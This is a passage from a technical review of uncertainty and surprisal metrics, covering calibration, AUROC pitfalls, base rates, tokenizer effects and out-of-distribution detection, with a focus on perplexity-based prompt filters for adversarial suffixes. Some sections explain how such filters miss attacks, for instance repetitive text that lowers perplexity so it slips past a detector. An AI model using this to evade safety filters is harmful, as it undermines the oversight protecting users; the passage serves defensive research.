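The reference must contain information that the small model lacks. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that disagreement among similar models reveals only part of their error, because it misses the errors they all share. They also found, however, that the part it reveals grows as a share of the error with model size.

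Other researchers use a second model to score answers for likely mistakes. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that, on tests of general knowledge, trivia and school mathematics, a second model's surprisal or entropy on an answer predicted errors better than the uncertainty of the model that wrote it. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that even among the 5% of answers with the lowest uncertainty by the model's own measure, disagreement between models was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

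That makes a second model useful as a detector, but it doesn't make it a safe source of labels.

 If a study validates one model's surprisal against another's, similar training data could make the two agree whether or not either is right.

### Calibrated and useless

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly and every answer gets a confidence score of 0.7. The scores are perfectly calibrated, because 70% of the answers are right, but they can't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones.

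Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use this constant predictor to argue that calibration alone is an inadequate test. A common measure of calibration sorts the N answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its mean confidence:

RMSCE = √( Σ_b (n_b / N) · (accuracy_b − confidence_b)² )

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b. The constant predictor puts all answers in one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.7, so the error is zero. Its discrimination (its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones) is no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5.

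Calibration also depends on the mix of questions. If the 70% is an average of 90% on geography questions and 50% on an equal number of medical questions, the constant score is perfectly calibrated overall but off by 0.2 on each subject.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues describe a predictor that ignores context and always gives each token its overall frequency in the language. This predictor is fully calibrated, and its entropy is the same at every position. S2 computed from it would average zero over ordinary text, as it should, but would rank tokens purely by rarity. The name "Saoirse" would score highly wherever it appeared, and a common word would score low even in the wrong place. An average S2 near zero on harmless text is therefore no evidence that S2 finds confusing tokens.

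Conversely, a metric can discriminate well without being calibrated. Multiplying every score by ten leaves AUROC unchanged, so a high AUROC can't show that an S2 of 1 has any fixed meaning. Liang and colleagues note that papers often report ranking performance as if it were calibration.

### When length affects both the score and the label

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that the kind of mistake a criterion makes matters more than one might expect.

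Random mistakes are fairly benign. Let A be the true AUROC, α the share of answers labelled right that are really wrong, and β the share labelled wrong that are really right. If these mistakes have nothing to do with the score, the measured AUROC is

0.5 + (1 − α − β) · (A − 0.5)

When α and β are both 10%, a method with a true score of 0.80 appears to score 0.74 and one with a true score of 0.70 appears to score 0.66, so the better method still ranks higher.

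The order can change when the same property biases both the score and the label. The main such property is length. Many studies label answers with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference. If the reference answer is "Paris", the F1 version of ROUGE-L gives the reply "Paris" a score of 1.0 but gives "The capital of France is Paris" only 0.29, because five of its six words aren't in the reference. With a common threshold of 0.5, the longer reply counts as wrong.

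Suppose the model gave every word a probability of 0.9. The probability of the whole reply is then 0.9 for the short version and 0.9⁶, or 0.53, for the long one. A score based on that probability rates the long reply as more uncertain, so it gets credit for detecting an error that doesn't exist. Perplexity is the same for both replies, so it gets no credit. A benchmark full of such cases would rank the first score above perplexity for no good reason.

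Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods on four models and four question-answering datasets, using seven criteria for correctness. The ranking of the methods changed with the criterion. Counting the tokens or characters in an answer was competitive under criteria based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last when a language model judged correctness. Four people also labeled each of 450 answers, and the language-model judges agreed with their labels more than the other criteria did.

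They recommend using such judges and checking them against human labels for each new task. They also warn against using the same model as judge and as part of the uncertainty method, since its mistakes could then affect both.

Dividing by length may not fully solve the problem. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes even length-normalised likelihood and per-token entropy as biased by length. A length-only baseline is a simple precaution. It would also suit prompt filters, since prompt length helped Alon and Kamfonas's classifier recognise attacks.

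### One attack in ten thousand prompts

Even with perfect labels, a detector's usefulness depends on how rare its target is. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless prompts. In a million prompts, the filter catches 95 of the 100 attacks and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless prompts. Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged prompts, or 0.9%, are attacks.

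In general, if π is the share of prompts that are attacks, the share of alarms that are real is

π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The same filter looks very different on different mixtures:

| Attacks among all prompts | Real attacks among alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

Test sets often contain a much higher proportion of attacks than real traffic does, so precision measured on them can be far higher than precision in real use. AUROC doesn't show this difference, because it is the same in every row. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one harmless prompt in 10,500, for half of the alarms to be real.

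Whether 0.9% is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. Sending 1% of traffic to a slower and better classifier may be worthwhile, but refusing 9,999 harmless requests to stop 95 attacks would be hard to defend.

### From token scores to one decision

A low false positive rate per token can still produce a high false positive rate per prompt. Suppose that a metric wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless tokens, that these errors are independent, and that one flagged token is enough to flag the prompt. About 10% of harmless 100-token prompts would then be flagged, and about 63% of harmless 1,000-token prompts (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Keeping the rate for 1,000-token prompts down to 1% would require a false positive rate of about one token in 100,000.

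In practice, false flags come in clusters, because an unusual name may split into several improbable tokens and a block of code may contain dozens. If they always came in groups of five, the same 0.1% of tokens would affect about 18% of the prompts instead of 63%.

Flagging a prompt for one token amounts to using the maximum score. The obvious alternatives are the mean over the whole prompt and the highest mean in any window of fixed length. An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Let harmless tokens have independent surprisals with an average of 3 nats, following an exponential distribution, which has a long tail of high values. Let an attacker end a prompt with a 20-token suffix that averages 9 nats, with a standard deviation of 3, for a total of 1,000 tokens. Each threshold allows about 1% of harmless prompts of that length to raise an alarm:

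| Rule | Threshold in nats | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the whole prompt | 3.2 | 13% |
| Highest single token | 34.5 | 1% |
| Highest mean of any 20 tokens | 6.8 | over 99% |

The suffix raises the prompt's mean by only 0.12 nats, little more than the mean normally varies. The maximum works even less well because a few of 1,000 harmless tokens will be very improbable by chance, so the threshold has to be far above any score in the suffix. A window works because twenty fairly high scores in a row are much rarer than one extreme score. Real surprisals are neither exponential nor independent, so the percentages are only illustrative, but the same trade-off applies to any score with a long tail.

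*Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) notes that the mean and the maximum both discard token positions. Shuffling a prompt's scores would change neither, although twenty high scores in a row are better evidence of a suffix than twenty scattered ones.

Windows keep some of that information only if their length roughly matches the target. In the example above, a 100-token window would miss most of the attacks. A 20-token window would also be poor at finding one wrong date in a model's answer, because nineteen ordinary tokens would dilute its score. For names and dates, Obeso and colleagues took the maximum over the tokens of each entity. This avoids the dilution and the thousand chances of a false alarm, but it requires another method to find the entities first.

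## Whether scores and thresholds carry over between models

Researchers choose a detector's threshold and window length using one model's scores, but a safety team may want to use the detector with another model. Ahmed and colleagues call LogitScope model-agnostic, and the software runs with any model in a widely used format. But they demonstrate it on only one text with one 135-million-parameter model, and they list studies across model architectures as future work.

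A claim that a score carries over from one model to another can mean any of three things:

- Ranking: both models give their highest scores to the same tokens.
- Threshold: a cut-off chosen on one model gives about the same true and false positive rates on the other.
- Interpretation: a given value means the same thing in both, for example that an S2 near 0 is normal and an S2 near 1 is confusing.

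Suppose one model gives four tokens S2 scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, and another gives each token half as much. Both models rank the tokens in the same order, so their AUROC is the same, but a threshold of 0.5 flags two tokens with the first model and none with the second. Conversely, a threshold can flag 1% of harmless prompts with both models, but not the same prompts. Even if both models flag the same token, one may do so because the token is out of place and the other because it was missing from the training data.

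An AUROC computed separately for each model therefore measures only ranking. Hu and colleagues got their best results after choosing λ and μ separately for each scoring model, so those results don't show that one setting would work for all models. The Calibrated Entropy Score has a similar limit, since Villani and colleagues fitted a new reference curve for every model.

### Vocabulary size and the S2 scale

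S2 divides the gap between surprisal and entropy by log|V| to make scores from different vocabularies comparable. The table shows what this does to a gap of 8 nats in three vocabulary sizes:

| Vocabulary | Used by | log\|V\| | S2 for a gap of 8 nats | Gap needed for an S2 of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,257 | GPT-2 | 10.82 | 0.74 | 7.58 |
| 128,256 | Llama 3 | 11.76 | 0.68 | 8.23 |
| 256,000 | Gemma | 12.45 | 0.64 | 8.72 |

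A threshold of 0.7 flags the token only with GPT-2. At the same entropy, a token has to be about a third as probable under Gemma as under GPT-2 to reach the threshold.

There is little reason to expect the gap to grow in proportion to log|V|, which would justify the division. At many positions a model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens, and the number of other tokens has almost no effect on surprisal or entropy. Doubling GPT-2's vocabulary by adding tokens that the model never predicts would lower the score in the first row from 0.74 to 0.69, putting the token below the threshold even though no prediction had changed. Reporting the gap in nats avoids this problem.

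### The same text in different tokens

Larger vocabularies tend to contain longer tokens, so the same text takes fewer of them. Suppose two models each assign a prompt a total surprisal of 300 nats, but the first splits it into 100 tokens and the second into 80. The mean surprisals are 3.0 and 3.75 nats per token, and the perplexities are 20 and 43. Both models assign the prompt the same probability, but a perplexity threshold of 30 would flag it only for the second model.

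*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* describes correcting for this by dividing the total surprisal by the number of characters or bytes. Either would make a threshold for whole prompts more comparable between models. But to compare how two models rank the parts of a prompt, we also need to divide the prompt into the same parts for both models, because one tokenizer may split "hosptial" into two tokens and another into three.

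Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) solved a version of this problem in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading Chinese*. Chinese has no spaces between words, and their eye-tracking datasets divided the characters differently from their models' tokenizer. They merged neighbouring pieces into the shortest stretches whose boundaries appeared in both divisions, then added up the surprisals within each stretch. In a detective novel, the two divisions matched without merging on only about half of the stretches. The same procedure should work for two models' tokenizers.

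Surprisal adds up exactly in this way, because the probability of a stretch is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Computing entropy over whole words is harder, because it means summing over infinitely many combinations of tokens. Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) had no efficient way to do this in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, so they used the entropy of the next token instead. A word-level version of S2 would need a similar approximation, which would still depend on the tokenizer.

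### Tokens that a model hardly saw in training

Developers often build a tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another, so some tokens, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", hardly ever appear in training. When a prompt contains one, the model may hallucinate or produce garbled text. These are among the clearest examples of confusing tokens, and researchers have tested for them in many models.

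Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked for undertrained tokens in three steps. They first checked which tokens the tokenizer could produce. They then scored each token from its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Finally, they tested the 2% of tokens that looked least trained, using repetitive prompts that would lead the model to repeat an ordinary token with high probability. They confirmed a token as undertrained if its probability stayed below 1% on every prompt.

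The ranking worked well on OLMo v1.7, whose training data is public. The scores correlated strongly with how often each token appeared in that data. Land and Bartolo ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens and confirmed 191, of which 175 were among the 993 ranked in the top 2%.

But the same 2% cut-off had very different results in different models. The share of tested tokens that they confirmed ranged from 0.5% in Jamba to 83% in Qwen1.5 32B. Even models with the same tokenizer differed:

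| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | 49 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 200 | 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 | 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 | 993 |
| Gemma | Gemma 2B | 3,161 | 5,117 |
| Gemma | Gemma 7B | 800 | 5,117 |

"SolidGoldMagikarp" is on the confirmed list for GPT-J and Phi-2 but not for GPT-2, whose tokenizer they both use. Land and Bartolo think this is because the newer models' training data was less like the text used to build the tokenizer. The behavioural test may also be stricter in some models than in others. Jamba's probabilities were often unusually close to one, and very few of its tokens stayed below 1%.

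An earlier online dispute concerned whether findings about these tokens in GPT-2 also held for GPT-3. The researchers who described the tokens had found that the tokens' embeddings clustered together in GPT-2. A critic replied that this was an artefact of GPT-2's design, which uses the same embeddings to read tokens and to predict them. The critic believed that GPT-3 used separate sets. Training a model never to predict a token that never occurs changes the embedding used for prediction, but if the model has a separate embedding for reading, training gives that embedding no information about the token.

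Land and Bartolo's results suggest that the critic was right about the measurement, although the problem is widespread. They needed one score for models that use the same embeddings for input and output, and another for most models that don't. They confirmed under-trained tokens in every model they tested, including GPT-J, which has GPT-2's tokenizer but separate embeddings. They also found that OpenAI's models older than GPT-4o mishandled many such tokens.

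Validating surprisal in the same way calls for a different test. Land and Bartolo's criterion, a probability below 1%, is equivalent to a surprisal above 4.6 nats, so it would partly test surprisal against itself. For closed models, they instead asked the model to repeat a string and checked whether it could, which would give a more independent label for validating surprisal.

Under-trained tokens also make it risky to use one model's scores to protect another. If the models have different tokenizers, a string that is a single under-trained token in the protected model may be several familiar tokens in the scoring model. The scoring model's score for that string could then be only mildly elevated, or high for some unrelated reason.

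### Larger models and human readers

We can also interpret a high surprisal as a sign that people would find the word unexpected. Psychologists test this with reading times, because people tend to spend longer on words that are harder to process.

Wilcox and colleagues used eye-tracking data from people reading encyclopedia-style articles in 11 languages. They used each word's length and frequency to predict how long readers looked at it, then checked whether adding surprisal improved the prediction. Surprisal from mGPT, a multilingual model, significantly improved predictions of gaze duration (the time spent on a word before the eyes first leave it) in every language. Each extra nat of surprisal was associated with roughly 3 to 6 milliseconds of extra reading time.

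Using entropy instead of surprisal made predictions of gaze duration worse in 7 of the 11 languages, but significantly worse in only 3. Using both improved predictions in 8 languages, significantly in 3. Readers seem to slow down somewhat when entropy is high, even after allowing for surprisal, but S2 lowers a token's score when entropy is high. This may still help find attacks, but reading times don't support treating S2 as a measure of human difficulty.

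Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found that better language models matched readers less closely. They tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with about 124 million to 66 billion parameters, on reading times for stories and newspaper editorials. In each family, the smallest model's surprisal fitted the reading times best, and the fit got worse with every increase in size.

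Part of the reason was that larger models predicted nouns, adjectives and especially names too well. They gave names such low surprisal that the predicted reading times were too short for names and too long for function words, such as conjunctions. A larger model can therefore change the ranking of tokens as well as the scale of their surprisal. It might give "Saoirse" low surprisal but still give "hosptial" high surprisal, which would reduce false alarms on names but make its surprisal a worse guide to what readers find unexpected.

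Oh and Schuler's follow-up, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), traced the poorer fit mainly to the amount of training data. For most of the models it examined, the fit was best after about two billion training tokens and then declined. Another possible explanation was that larger models had memorised the passages used in the reading experiments. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) trained models on text that overlapped minimally with those passages, and the larger models still fitted worse. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) extends the finding to brain scans.

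Michaelov and Levy (2026) offer an explanation in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*. An n-gram model predicts a word from only the few words before it. They argue that readers usually move on from a word too quickly to have fully integrated everything that came before, so reading times mostly reflect these local patterns. They followed Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters through training. In almost all cases, surprisal correlated most strongly with reading times when it was also most similar to n-gram surprisal. This fits the peak at two billion tokens, but it is a correlation across stages of training, and other things change during training too.

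Zhu and colleagues' results in Chinese make the pattern less general. They trained five models on the same 30 billion tokens with the same tokenizer, so differences between the models should come from size. The table shows how much surprisal improved the prediction of total reading time late in training, measured as the increase in log-likelihood:

| Text | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
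| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

The rows aren't comparable with one another because the datasets differ greatly in size. Surprisal helped at every model size, but larger models did better on the novel, while the largest model lost most of the advantage on the encyclopedia-style passages. Similarity to n-grams could help explain the decline on the news reports and encyclopedia-style passages, but not the improvement on the novel. A study with only one of these texts could have concluded that larger models do better or that they do worse, depending on the text.

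These studies are relevant to finding text that confuses people. For that use, a larger scoring model isn't automatically better, and a threshold validated with a small model may flag different words with a larger one. None of the studies tested attacks, and an attack suffix can be improbable under a large model whether or not that model's surprisal tracks reading times.

### Why post-training can raise scores on ordinary text

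Post-training is the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a text predictor into a chatbot. It can leave the tokenizer unchanged and still move the scores. To see why, recall that surprisal minus entropy averages H(q) + KL(q‖p) − H(p) on human text, where q is how often people write each token and p is the scoring model's probability for it. This is the average surprisal when people choose the token, less the average when the model does, so we can also write it as

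Σ_v (q(v) − p(v)) · (−log p(v))

This average gap is positive when people choose tokens that the model considers improbable more often than the model expects.

Suppose that after "Thanks for your", 70% of people write "help" and 30% write "time". The table shows what happens as a model with a vocabulary of 128,256 concentrates its probability on "help":

| Probability of "help" | Probability of "time" | Average gap in nats | S2 of "time" |
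|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 2.07 | 0.59 |

In the last row, an ordinary word that three in ten people would write scores as high as a typical token in an adversarial suffix. The example is extreme, but post-training could plausibly have a milder version of this effect, because it rewards a model for giving preferred responses rather than matching the full range of what people write. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* compares base and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models and finds that tuning lowered entropy and raised log loss, which is consistent with this effect.

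The average gap can also be zero when the model is badly wrong. If the model gave "help" and "time" a probability of 0.5 each, both would have a surprisal equal to the entropy, so the gap would be zero whichever of the two words people wrote. A mean near zero on harmless text therefore doesn't show that a model predicts human writing well.

The formula also applies when another model wrote the text, as when one model writes prompts for another. If the writing model produced "help" 95% of the time and the scoring model assigned it a probability of 70%, the average gap would be −0.21 nats. A threshold set on human-written prompts could then flag too few machine-written ones and miss some that contain an attack.

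### What the chat template adds

A chat model normally receives a prompt inside a template, with special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The same words can have different probabilities with and without the template, because the model predicts each token from everything before it. A system prompt about cooking, for example, should make "simmer" less surprising in the user's message. Developers also often train chat models to predict only the assistant's replies, so that stage doesn't directly train the model to predict users' messages, which is the prediction a prompt filter uses.

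The template's own tokens can distort a score in either direction. Predictable markers lower the mean of a short prompt, while markers that the model finds nearly impossible to predict can raise the score. Land and Bartolo found that Jamba's start-of-text marker never had a probability much above one in a hundred million in their tests, although the model had clearly seen it in training. That probability gives a surprisal of about 18 nats, which would push S2 well above 1 if the detector scored the marker. A detector should keep such tokens in the context but exclude them from the score. A threshold set without a template should be checked again with one.

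### When only the top few probabilities are available

Commercial model APIs may return only the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Moslonka and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, designed a score for this situation called the entropy production rate (EPR). They sum −p · log p over the K most likely tokens at each position in an answer, then average these sums over the answer.

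The sum is always too low, because it leaves out the remaining tokens. If their combined probability is Q and there are M of them, the missing entropy is largest when they are all equally likely:

missing entropy ≤ −Q · (log Q − log M)

In 180,000 tokens written by Mistral Small, the median Q was below 0.0001 with K at 10. For Q equal to 0.0001, the bound is about 0.002 nats even if M is the rest of the model's 131,072-token vocabulary, which is negligible. (The researchers use a tighter bound, because their system chose each token from only the top 50.)

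Across four instruction-tuned models with roughly 8 to 24 billion parameters, EPR's AUROC for detecting wrong answers on TriviaQA ranged from 0.746 for Mistral Small to 0.814 for Ministral, using the top 15 probabilities. A weighted version, which learns from labelled answers how much each rank should count and also uses the highest contribution from each rank, reached 0.820 to 0.858. For several models, performance stopped improving beyond about the top 8 to 10 probabilities, so access to the full distribution may add little for short factual answers.

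These AUROCs are evidence that the ranking of answers holds under truncation in each model. They don't show that one EPR threshold would work for all four. The weighted score may also be hard to compare across models, even though it is always between 0 and 1, because its weights come from labels that depend on which model wrote the answers.

The approximation could be much worse for S2. If a model considers 500 names equally likely in the unnamed village example, each has a probability of 0.002, so surprisal and entropy are both 6.21 nats and S2 is 0. With only the top 20 names visible, the entropy sum falls to 0.25 nats. With GPT-2's vocabulary, S2 then rises to 0.55, and an ordinary village name looks like part of an adversarial suffix. Rescaling the 20 probabilities to sum to one raises the entropy to 3.0 nats but lowers S2 only to 0.30, when it should be 0. The median Q does not reflect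 this error because it describes a typical position in a model's own answers.

Prompt filters also have a problem with missing probabilities. EPR needs only the most likely tokens, but surprisal needs the probability of the token that occurred, and an adversarial token will often be outside the top 20. The defender then knows only that its surprisal is at least that of the twentieth token. If the twentieth token has a probability of 0.0001, the surprisal is at least 9.2 nats, which may be enough to justify a flag. If the probability is 0.002, the surprisal is at least 6.2 nats, which does not distinguish the token from an ordinary village name with that surprisal.

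## Whether they carry over between domains, languages and tasks

Even with the same scoring model, a threshold that works for customer-service chats may not work for clinical notes, computer code or Finnish text.

### Why harmless text has different baselines

Let q_d stand for the frequencies with which people writing in a domain d actually continue a text, and p for the scoring model's probabilities. The average surprisal of harmless text from that domain is then

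mean surprisal = H(q_d) + KL(q_d‖p)

The entropy H(q_d) is high when writers have many reasonable choices, as in fiction, and low when they follow a formula, as in standard contracts. The KL term is high when the model learned little about the domain, as might happen with a hospital's shorthand. The tokenizer can widen these differences by splitting unfamiliar words into more pieces. Code and web addresses, which the Gemini researchers warned about, are an example of the same problem.

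Here is an invented example. A company uses one filter for refund requests and for clinical notes. In both domains the mean surprisal of harmless prompts follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4 nats, and an attack raises a prompt's mean by 1 nat. The filter flags anything above 4 nats:

| Domain (invented) | Average for harmless prompts | Harmless prompts flagged | Attacks flagged |
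|---|---|---|---|
| Refund requests | 2.5 nats | under 0.01% | 11% |
| Clinical notes | 3.8 nats | 31% | 98% |

The filter misses most attacks on the refund service and flags nearly a third of the harmless clinical notes. Yet within each domain, the score separates attacks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96. Pooling equal numbers of prompts from the two domains lowers the AUROC to 0.81, because harmless clinical notes tend to score higher than attacks on the refund service.

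The result also depends on where the test prompts come from. The AUROC would be 0.30 if all the attacks were refund requests and all the harmless prompts were clinical notes, but almost 1 if the sources were swapped, mostly because the topics differ. A study that takes its attacks from one kind of text and its harmless prompts from another may therefore be measuring the topic.

S2 should remove part of this problem. If the scoring model's uncertainty about clinical notes matches how varied they are, subtracting entropy cancels the higher baseline. The subtraction doesn't help when the model is confident and wrong about an unfamiliar domain, for example because it assigns high probability to ordinary English where doctors write abbreviations.

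### Unfamiliar data can have low surprisal

Out-of-distribution detection means identifying data unlike a model's training data. The obvious method, flagging data to which the model assigns low probability, can fail when the new data has much lower entropy than the training data, because the lower entropy can offset the increase that unfamiliarity causes in the KL term of the formula above.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that an image model can assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to the kind it was trained on. They trained a model named Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of things like dogs, trucks and horses, and then tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Their measure, bits per dimension, is roughly the average surprisal of each colour value in an image, in bits,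 so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464, and the house numbers averaged 2.389.

A Glow model trained on house numbers averaged 2.057 bits on them. If we use that as a rough estimate of their entropy, the CIFAR-10 model's unfamiliarity with house numbers added about 0.33 bits. But house numbers were about 1.4 bits easier to predict than CIFAR-10 photographs to begin with, so the CIFAR-10 model still averaged fewer bits on them than on the photographs.

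The same thing happened when Nalisnick and colleagues trained on images of clothing and tested on handwritten digits (2.958 and 1.833 bits, respectively), and they saw it in two other types of model. It did not happen in reverse, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the failure as particularly likely when the new data is "simpler" than the training data. The prompts full of exclamation marks in Alon and Kamfonas's study are an equivalent in text.

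### Comparing a text with a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed a correction to likelihood for recognising DNA from types of bacteria that a model had not encountered in training. Likelihood alone gave an AUROC of 0.626, partly because it depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence. That share varies widely among bacteria and is a poor indicator of whether a type is new.

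They therefore trained a second model, the background model, on the same sequences after replacing some of the letters at random. Replacing 10% to 20% usually worked well. The damaged sequences keep most of their overall composition but lose many of their finer patterns. The score is the log-likelihood ratio

LLR(x) = log p_θ(x) − log p_θ0(x)

where p_θ is the ordinary model and p_θ0 the background model. This equals the background model's surprisal minus the ordinary model's. Anything that makes a sequence easy or hard for both models cancels, and a low ratio suggests unfamiliar data.

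| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC of likelihood | AUROC of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images | Handwritten digits | 0.091 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.931 |
| Known bacteria | Bacteria discovered later | 0.626 | 0.755 |

The correction worked on images, where detection had almost completely failed without it. It helped much less on DNA, which is closer to language because both are sequences of discrete symbols. Ren and colleagues ran no experiments on text.

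Hu and colleagues' method for locating adversarial suffixes also compares two likelihoods, one from the language model and one that assumes an attacker picks tokens uniformly at random. The second gives every token the same surprisal in every domain, so it can't correct for a domain's baseline surprisal.

A background model could help, but comparing surprisal under the two models measures how characteristic a token is of a domain. Suppose a hospital compares a model trained on clinical notes with a general one. A drug name might have a surprisal of 4 nats under the clinical model and 11 under the general one, for a log-likelihood ratio of 7. A token in an adversarial suffix might have a surprisal of 12 under both models, and the word "the" might have 1 under both, so each would have a ratio of 0. A low ratio shows only that a token isn't characteristic of clinical notes, so the hospital would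 still need to look at the surprisal itself to find suffixes.

### Two kinds of shift in text

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, tested whether perplexity can be used to detect unfamiliar text, and found that this depends on the kind of shift. They define two kinds relative to a classifier's task. In a background shift, the style or subject changes but the task stays the same, as when a classifier that judges whether film reviews are positive receives restaurant reviews. In a semantic shift, the text belongs to a category the classifier never learned, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers.

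The researchers used 14 pairs of English datasets, 12 with a background shift and two with a semantic one. For each pair they fine-tuned GPT-2 on the familiar dataset and used its perplexity as one score. The other score was the confidence of a RoBERTa classifier trained on the same dataset, with low confidence taken as a sign of unfamiliar text. The table shows five of the pairs:

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Shift | AUROC of perplexity | AUROC of confidence |
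|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Sentence pairs (RTE) | Background | 0.946 | 0.787 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Sentence pairs (RTE) | Background | 0.680 | 0.765 |
| Five news categories | Other news categories | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Four encyclopedia categories | Other categories | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |

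Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background shifts, and confidence did better on both semantic shifts. Two pairs are weak evidence for the second result, but it makes sense. A news story about an unfamiliar topic still reads like a news story, so GPT-2 may predict most of its words well. Later studies that kept the distinction between background and semantic shifts include *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) and *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (2023).

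A metric can have a high AUROC in this experiment and still be a poor filter. Perplexity separated business reviews from film reviews almost perfectly, but the classifier was slightly more accurate on the business reviews (94.4%) than on the film reviews it had trained for (93.8%), so rejecting them would have gained nothing. But when the classifier moved from SNLI to RTE, its accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points. Perplexity was high in both cases, so it detected the change of text but didn't show whether the change reduced accuracy.

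Arora and colleagues also tested perplexity on eight collections of deliberately difficult examples, and its AUROC was below 0.5 on six. Adding "and true is true" five times to a sentence gave an AUROC of 0.196, because repetition is easy to predict. A collection that swapped words for their opposites gave 0.045, because the two sentences in each example were otherwise nearly identical. The researchers warn that attackers could use repetition to get past a detector based on a language model. In a prompt filter, a repetitive passage could lower the perplexity of the whole prompt, though measuring perplexity in a short window over the suffix would still detect the suffix.

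### What an AUROC below 0.5 means for a fixed rule

In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, perplexity has AUROCs of 0.55, 0.76 and 0.20 on three collections. These average 0.50, the same as chance, although perplexity is a useful detector in the collection where it scores 0.76 and a harmful one where it scores 0.20.

Where the AUROC is 0.20, harmless passages usually score higher than adversarial ones. Flagging low scores instead of high ones would raise that AUROC to 0.80, but would lower the other collection's from 0.76 to 0.24. A deployed filter has one fixed rule, usually "flag high scores", and its designers may not know which kind of text it will receive.

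For a rough calculation, suppose that scores in each collection follow normal distributions with equal spread for harmless and adversarial passages, and that each threshold flags 1% of the harmless ones. The filter would then flag about 9% of adversarial passages where the AUROC is 0.76 and 1.6% where it is 0.55. Where the AUROC is 0.20, it would flag only 0.02% of adversarial passages, compared with 1% of harmless ones, so a flag would be evidence that a passage is harmless.

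Flagging both unusually high and unusually low scores would avoid choosing which direction indicates an attack. But it would split the permitted false alarms between the two ends, so it would catch fewer attacks wherever the usual direction is correct.

### Wrong claims in four languages

*MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for finding false claims in models' answers in English, French, Spanish and German. Four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families, answered factual questions, and a rule-based program split their answers into short claims. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 compared each claim with a Wikipedia page, and the researchers kept only the answers where the two GPT models agreed on every claim. That left 4,873 of the 6,448 answers, containing 20,751 claims. Many of the removed answers were ambiguous, so the test is probably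 easier than real use.

| Method | AUROC | Added time, as a share of generation time |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen token | 0.732 | 0.5% |
| Token entropy | 0.737 | 0.5% |
| SAR | 0.746 | 22% |
| CCP | 0.772 | 124% |

SAR and CCP use a separate language model to compare meanings. CCP had the highest AUROC but detected only 48% of false claims at a 10% false positive rate. Token entropy came fairly close with a tiny fraction of the computation.

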